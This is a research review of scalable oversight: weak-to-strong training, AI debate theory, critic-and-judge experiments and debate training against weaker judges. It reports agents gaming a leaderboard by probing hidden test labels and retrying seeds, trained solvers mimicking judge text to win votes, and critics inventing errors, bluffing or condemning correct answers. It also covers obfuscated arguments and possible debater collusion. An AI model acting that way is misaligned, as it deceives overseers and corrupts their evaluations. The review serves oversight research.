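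*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes this for students that learn linearly with squared error. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only relevant difference is whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. When it can, it does worse than its supervisors because it reproduces those errors and adds others that it would make even with correct labels.

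The most accurate weighted combination of several supervisors can be a poor choice for the same reason. It may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have ignored, while relying on one whose small errors the student copies in full.

Developers cannot find the better supervisor just by collecting more unlabelled data. In the example, if the correct outputs were 1.5 higher than stated, the second supervisor would be perfect, but both supervisors' labels would be unchanged. Li and Cai constructed a case with two equally plausible truths. Learning from a given supervisor reduces the error by 3 under one and raises it by 1 under the other. Without correct labels, any method for telling which truth holds is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

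Some correct labels can settle the choice between supervisors. The number needed depends mainly on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, and it does not grow with the size of the student's internal representation. These guarantees require the student's output to change linearly with the labels, which does not happen when a language model is fully fine-tuned. For language models, the result is therefore more a warning about choosing a supervisor by accuracy than a usable method.

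### Models that make the same mistakes

Evidence from language models points in the same direction. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The basic version of the measure is

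(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, this gives 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and the probability they give each option.

The researchers trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. When the researchers controlled for those differences, it was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

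Some of the gain came from information that the supervisor had and the student lacked. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on the weak labels answered 42% of these correctly. The same students answered 72% of questions correctly where the supervisor was wrong and the strong model trained on correct labels was right.

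The usual ceiling, a student's accuracy after training on correct labels, is therefore too low. On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy, and their supervisors, already trained on the task, were 4.1 points better. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points. Correct labels would have raised it by 11.2 points, so by these averages the students recovered about 46% of the gap between their supervisors and the usual ceiling. Combining all the knowledge in both models would have raised it by 14.1 points, and the students recovered only 33% of the gap to that higher ceiling.

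The gain from a supervisor with different strengths may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models into bands of similar accuracy, compared pairs from different developers within each band, and found that errors were more similar in the more accurate bands. Because each pair had about equal accuracy, this does not directly show that weak supervisors are becoming more like much stronger students. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the questions were multiple choice.

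Shared errors affect judges too. Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, after controlling for accuracy. In Zhou's experiments, requiring three judges from different model families to agree gave little protection, and shared errors may help explain why.

### AI agents search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, similar to the reward-modelling task on which students had done so badly in 2023.

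Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

Many of their methods used the strong model's own knowledge to find bad labels. One, which recovered 78%, treats each weak label as uncertain evidence. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of example and prefers answer A, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

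(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37,

so the student trains on a label that leans towards B. The method then uses the trained student to improve its estimates of the supervisor's reliability, and repeats the process. Another method, which recovered 75%, keeps only half the examples, favouring those whose labels match the labels of similar examples in the strong model's internal representation.

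The 97% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the researchers disqualified the entries where they detected such shortcuts.

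Results on new tasks are a better test. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the student's own untrained judgements were much less reliable. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the large model's preferences well enough, since they used only a simple forced choice between A and B. Methods that the agents find may still transfer to larger models in other areas. In a later Anthropic study on reducing failures such as deception, the agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

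### Would human errors behave like a small model's?

All these experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, and Burns and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the two may make different kinds of mistakes. Strong models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they become very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. They get no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. A superhuman student might therefore copy human errors more easily and answer as a person would, in which case the experiments would overstate how well the method works.

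The misfit theorem makes the objection more precise. Students drop only the errors they cannot fit, and a strong model can easily fit a misconception that most people share. Averaging over many human labellers would not remove the misconception, because most of them would share it, just as every supervisor shares the constant shift in the straight-line example.

Experiments in which Burns and colleagues varied the type of error provide a partial reply. Students did generalize better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. But the confidence loss could still help when the errors were easy to imitate, so developers would not have to rely on the student's inability to copy them. The researchers suggested a more direct test, in which children of about eight or nine would label data for the strongest available models.

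A related worry is that the student may have seen people solve similar tasks in its pretraining data. The labels then only have to bring out knowledge that people have written down, which doesn't exist for tasks that only a superhuman system can do. To test this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained on unlabeled images. The students still did much better than AlexNet. This only partly answers the worry, because people recognize everyday objects well.

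A student that overcomes its supervisor's errors might still become unreliable as a reward model once developers train a policy against it. Burns and colleagues did not test this; they measured only how accurately their reward models predicted preferences.

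## Critics and debaters that are stronger than the judge they address

A judge that cannot assess an answer alone may be able to do so with help from a strong critic or a pair of strong debaters, because it then only has to settle a narrow point. Most tests of this idea use fixed models, which have had no chance to learn the particular judge's weaknesses.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

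In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the game that most later work builds on. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first model argues that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance but can assess each reply. The debate can also stay short, because a single flaw that the opponent cannot explain away is enough to defeat an answer.

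The debate proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They support the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

Suppose the judge is a simple program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H answers a question q alone, it can handle the problems in the class P. If a model proposes a solution x and H checks it, the pair can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If an opponent may then object with y, the model deserves to win when

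there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A limited judge can settle a large question, such as how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. The answer is 168. Suppose a debater claims 170, with 95 below 500 and 75 above. The opponent knows that the second figure should be 73, so it challenges the upper half. The debater must then split its claim about that half, and the opponent challenges one of the new halves. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers up to a trillion, this takes about 40 rounds, but the judge still only has to add up a few figures and test one number.

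The researchers also ran a small experiment with a classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The lying debater had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, and did much better without this rule.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that makes no errors. It allows any gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, but Irving and colleagues warned that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They suggested using two copies of the same model. They also expected that judges need some minimum level of ability, and did not know whether people meet it.

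### Errors that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even when the debaters are equally strong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a number built from two primes large enough to make factoring it infeasible. A quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factors and split this claim into two parts: it has none below some value X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but has to factor the number to say which. If the debaters keep splitting the range, the honest one has to guess each time.

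A judge could learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano found they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. In these versions, the debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

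Spot checks rarely help a judge evaluate a long argument. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because in both cases the checked steps are usually fine and the opponent insists there is an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

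Debates become harder to judge as the debaters get further ahead of the judge. An expert may be right because of concepts and intuitions built up over years, and explaining these to a layperson can turn a short argument into an enormous one. The dishonest debater also has a computational advantage, because it can produce in polynomial time an argument that takes exponential time to refute.

### Protecting the honest debater

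In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed this advantage by making debaters write down the whole argument. In the simplest version, one debater carries out the task and records every step. The other claims that one step is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because an honest debater can check every written step, it needs little more computation than the task itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

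Human judgements vary, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose a debater reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out one study, claiming that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this figure.

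The number of ratings depends on the square of K, a limit on how far the final result can move when the individual judgements shift slightly. It does not grow with the length of the task, but it can still be very large. With K = 1 and the constants printed in the paper, the judge would collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows, not how many a judge would need in practice.

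The proof also requires an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and a strong model's best reasons may not amount to one. It assumes the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not settle what happens when people are consistently wrong about some of the steps.

Writing everything down also gives up much of the appeal of debate, which was that the debaters could go straight to the disputed part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs to try to keep this advantage. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. A human judges the last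 subclaim. If the prover named the direction correctly, it scores in proportion to the estimator's error.

Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover uses the same trick again, the error falls to 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it cannot locate.

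For every dishonest prover, the theorem guarantees an estimator that keeps the prover's average score low without needing vastly more computation. An honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, but only if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A chain of 20 claims that must all hold has ρ = 20, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to 20%. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in an early version's definition of stability.

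The computation required again depends heavily on the protocol's parameters. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's gains below this amount, and its computation grows with the inverse square of the gain it allows, which is a factor of about 17 million here. The computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

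The proof constructs the estimator only after fixing the prover's strategy. If the prover then improves, the guarantee does not hold until the estimator has adapted. A generator and discriminator have a similar problem when one of them stops learning. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for ways to check a single prover efficiently without an opponent.

### Early experiments

Many early experiments gave the judge less information than the debaters as a stand-in for a gap in ability. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had strong language models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. The debates made weaker judges more accurate, and more persuasive debaters raised accuracy further. Some of this gain probably came from the debaters passing on evidence, because debate helped less when the judge had the text.

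In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, programming and logic. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, where no information was hidden from the judge, than on tasks with hidden information. Debate also did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that larger models wrote better critiques but also gave answers that were harder to criticize. A larger model is therefore not necessarily better at criticizing its own work.

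### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested critics on tasks where the judge could see everything. In debate, a proposer wrote a solution, and the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Both then argued their case over two rounds, and a weaker judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution with no critic. The models chose their own positions in both setups. Assigning positions would have put the consultant at a disadvantage.

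The tasks were 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The researchers measured the judge's macro-F1. For each of the two labels, the F1 score is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for the label "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. The measure therefore penalizes a judge that approves everything.

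| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change with debate, macro-F1 points | Judge did its own check (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
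| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero, but the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about 3 to 5 points. The percentages in the last column come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

Debate helped in the pairs where the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. A debater's lead in solving problems did not predict whether debate would help. On the programming problems, debate helped with the larger Qwen debater, which led its judge by 8.5 points, but not with the smaller one, which led by 13.2.

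Elasky and colleagues' second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claim. The successful judges worked through the counterexample or alternative rule that the critic offered. The other two judges often just summarized what the participants had said, and did so more often when a critic was present. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers also acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

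The gains may not have required the judge to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge that simply copied the critic would have done about as well. Checking protects against a critic that deliberately misleads the judge, but the critics in this experiment were free to give their own assessments.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy. This matters for training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards it. A second consultant could not replace the critic. On programming problems, adding one made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

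### A better judge needs less help

The researchers then gave the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts to a judge of the same size as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 0.140 to 0.033, because the larger judge could find most of the errors on its own that the critic had been pointing out. The smaller judge with a critic still did slightly better than the larger judge without one.

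Part of the original benefit of debate came from the judge's instructions, which required it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and construct its own test case. The smaller judge sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing so. Simpler instructions raised the smaller judge's consultancy score to 0.774 and halved the benefit of debate to 0.073. With the larger judge and the simpler instructions, the remaining benefit of 0.019 was not statistically significant.

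Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique is therefore the more efficient choice for labelling answers. The result does not settle whether rebuttals would matter against a debater determined to deceive the judge, which is the case the theory of debate is about.

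### Human judges and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of the 507 human participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

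Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single model argued for an assigned statement, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate result is encouraging but modest, because guessing would give 50% and the debate group started below that. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

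AI judges without any implanted belief gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, answered almost three quarters of the questions correctly before reading both sides and lost that advantage entirely afterward.

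The AI judges started with much higher accuracy than the people, so they had less room to improve. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the AI judges to hold the false general belief, which brought overall starting accuracy down to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed. Among the Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief, accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Judges given the false belief may have just been following their instructions, so their results are weaker evidence about real misconceptions than the human result.

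Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three, and forcing identical judges to reach a consensus reduced accuracy.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

If a weak judge cannot tell which debater is right, the debaters could try to settle the question between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each of up to five turns, both models identified the crux, the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then read the discussion and gave the final answer.

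| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, dataset and consultant pair. The average for debate is about what a judge would get by choosing between the two answers at random, so the debates narrowed the options but did not, on average, help these judges choose. Two models that never responded to each other were more useful, so the arguing itself seems to have made the judges' choices worse.

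Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths, using one pair of consultants. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was better by about 3 to 4 points for stronger ones. The pattern fits their theory, which assumes that a judge's choice between two debaters becomes random as its ability approaches zero. When the models reach a consensus, the judge doesn't have to make that choice.

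But the judge then has little left to decide. When the consultants agreed, it accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always trusting the better consultant in each pair would have been 64.6% accurate on the same questions, slightly better than disagreement resolution. The researchers assume that the consultants are trying to find the truth, and they warn that two models can agree on a wrong answer.

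### Can a judge be too weak to help?

A critic can help a judge that cannot solve the task itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the grid puzzles, yet a critic improved its verdicts as much as those of a judge that could solve most of the programming problems it judged. A judge can easily see that a proposed rule for a grid puzzle is wrong once a critic points to a square that contradicts it.

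A judge that cannot assess the arguments themselves is worse off, and Gemma-3-4B seems to fall below the threshold that Irving and colleagues suspected. When one strong model told the truth and another lied, it did no better than chance, and it would have been more accurate without hearing either. This suggests that adding debaters can make a judge less accurate when they are far stronger than it is.

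The threshold probably depends on the task as well as the judge. The human judges' starting accuracy suggests they knew less about the disputed topics than any of the AI judges, but they still gained from debate.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge together before relying on them, by checking whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. For safety, the test should also include a critic instructed to mislead the judge. Otherwise, a judge that accepts every claim would pass as long as the critic was honest.

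## Debate training with a weaker judge

If developers reward a critic based on the judge's verdict, the critic can learn what that particular judge finds convincing, and so can the model whose answers it attacks. Debate training therefore optimizes both roles against a judge that usually stays frozen. Developers hope that each role will stop the other from exploiting the judge.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent did not produce a similar gain. The judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, so it was weaker than the debaters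 only in its access to the stories. The debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment did not test whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### How the training game works

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested exactly that. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The policy plays both sides of a game with two or three turns:

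1. As the solver, it reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. In some runs, the solver then writes a rebuttal.

The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share r of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. The critic therefore gets a higher reward when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one.

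The solver and the critic share one set of weights. For each problem, the training program picks a turn at random and plays the game once up to that point. The policy then writes several alternatives for that turn, and the program plays each one out to a verdict. Only these alternatives contribute to the update. In a two-turn game, about half of each batch trains the solver and half trains the critic.

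The answer key plays no part in the reward. The researchers use it only to measure the policy's accuracy and to check the judge, which they do with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and FN the correct ones it rejects. A judge that accepts 63 of 70 correct answers and 6 of 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.69. If the critic persuades it to accept only 20 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20. The coefficient therefore detects exploitation by the critic as well as by the solver, whereas a count of wrongly accepted answers would fall from 6 to 3 and make the judge look better.

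### What the opponent changed

Without a critic, training followed the usual pattern of overoptimization. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined, and the correlation between the judge's assessments and the truth fell steadily. The solver had learned to add commentary made to look like the judge's or the critic's words. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost 100% of the time by the 60% mark. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

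With a critic, the judge's correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

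Taking the judge-only result as the floor and the answer-key result as the ceiling, debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. This percentage is less certain than the ordering. The ceiling comes from a single run, and its 95% interval extends down to 75.9%, at which debate would have recovered about 65%. Debate's own interval extends down to 73.7%, which would reduce the share to 23%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because it treats several answers to one problem as independent.

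A gain of two points is small, and the researchers consider it more important that accuracy did not decline. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so a method that holds its peak accuracy is useful to them even if the peak is barely higher.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The debate policy had therefore probably moved less from its starting point at any given step than the judge-only policy. A judge-only run at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of the critic from the effect of slower training.

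A test between saved versions of the policy suggests that slow training is not the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues paired solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. If the solver had merely been slow to discover the judge's weaknesses, its win rate should have kept rising. Kenton and colleagues also saw no clear cycling of the kind that can keep a generator and discriminator from converging.

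In a further experiment, training on only a fifth of the problems made the judge-only policy exploit the judge sooner. The smaller dataset hurt learning from the answer key more than learning to satisfy the judge. A likely reason is that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy to fool it on almost any problem.

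### Starting from a policy told to cheat

Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. By the end, the solver was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems, presumably because this won votes more easily than defending a wrong answer.

When the researchers used a weaker judge and told both sides to mislead it, peak accuracy again roughly matched debate with the normal instructions. But training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors. The result is mildly encouraging because the reward was strong enough to override a written instruction. The experiment did not include a model that had acquired a harmful goal through training, and such a model may be much harder to change.

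Debate also assumes both sides are trying to win. If a model preferred to deceive the judge, two copies of it could agree on a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to begin debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude, rather than use debate to repair a model that already is.

### How the critic came to dominate

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The policy's accuracy collapsed as a result. They fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty proportional to the excess. Training and peak accuracy looked similar at all three limits.

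Part of the critic's advantage comes from moving second. It sees the solution before it writes, so it can choose the attack that best suits it, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. In the two-turn game, the solver also has no chance to reply.

Another part comes from the reward. Once the policy solves about three quarters of the problems, the critic can gain votes on those solutions only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues at first told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to attack every time. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. At 150 words, it sometimes used bold type and emphatic language.

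In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do this reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognize more errors than it could convince the judge of. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

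The word limit removes the critic's easiest way of exploiting the judge, but it restricts honest critiques as much as empty ones, and a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to exploitation of the judge by default unless developers restrict the players, and Carro and colleagues call such exploitation an open challenge.

### A weaker judge and the value of a rebuttal

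To widen the gap between policy and judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then solve almost none of the problems by itself. With no critic, the solver exploited this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's correlation with the truth, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. The policy's accuracy was also highest with a critique and rebuttal, lower with a critique alone, and lowest with no critic.

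With the rebuttal, the policy trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and only a critique. The judge's correlation started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, because training with a mediocre judge that doesn't get worse still moves the policy in roughly the right direction.

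The rebuttal had no such benefit with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals when the debaters were fixed models. The rebuttal probably helped with the weakened judge because the critic had learned to bluff against it. The critic constantly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and a judge that cannot check such claims needs someone to contradict them. With a rebuttal, the judge went back to discussing the mathematics, although the solver's rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations.

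So the extra turns made up for some of the judge's weakness without making the debate any more honest. The researchers weakened the judge by taking away its time to think, but it still came from the same family of models as the policy and shared much of the policy's knowledge. A judge that lacked the relevant concepts might gain less from an extra turn.

### When the judge rejects correct answers and the policy still improves

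Another team's debate training, also from 2026, had a more troubling result. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, an older set of competition problems. One version of the debate ended after a single critique, while the other added a rebuttal and a final turn for the critic.

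Accuracy on held-out problems rose throughout training in both versions and ended between that of two comparison runs, one rewarded by the judge alone and the other by the answer key. But in the longer game, the judge's verdicts were correct far less often after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In the longer game, it would also approve the solution at first, then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

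A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, also deteriorated, but more slowly. It could classify the solutions almost perfectly at the start, so the debate runs with this judge did no better than the run with no critic.

Accuracy can rise even when the judge rejects most correct solutions, because training compares answers with one another. Suppose the critic has persuaded the judge to reject so many solutions that it accepts only 10% of correct ones and 2% of wrong ones. The difference between the two rates, J in Rad and colleagues' notation, is 0.08. Because J is above zero, the solver keeps improving in their simplest model, but slowly. If half of the solutions are correct, the judge accepts 6% overall, so it rejects all eight solutions in 61% of groups of eight (0.94^8), and the solver learns nothing from those groups.

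The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, the starting policy could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the other team had to limit the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore reflect learning to fit a known method within that limit. The results come from a single random seed.

### Is a dishonest critic acceptable?

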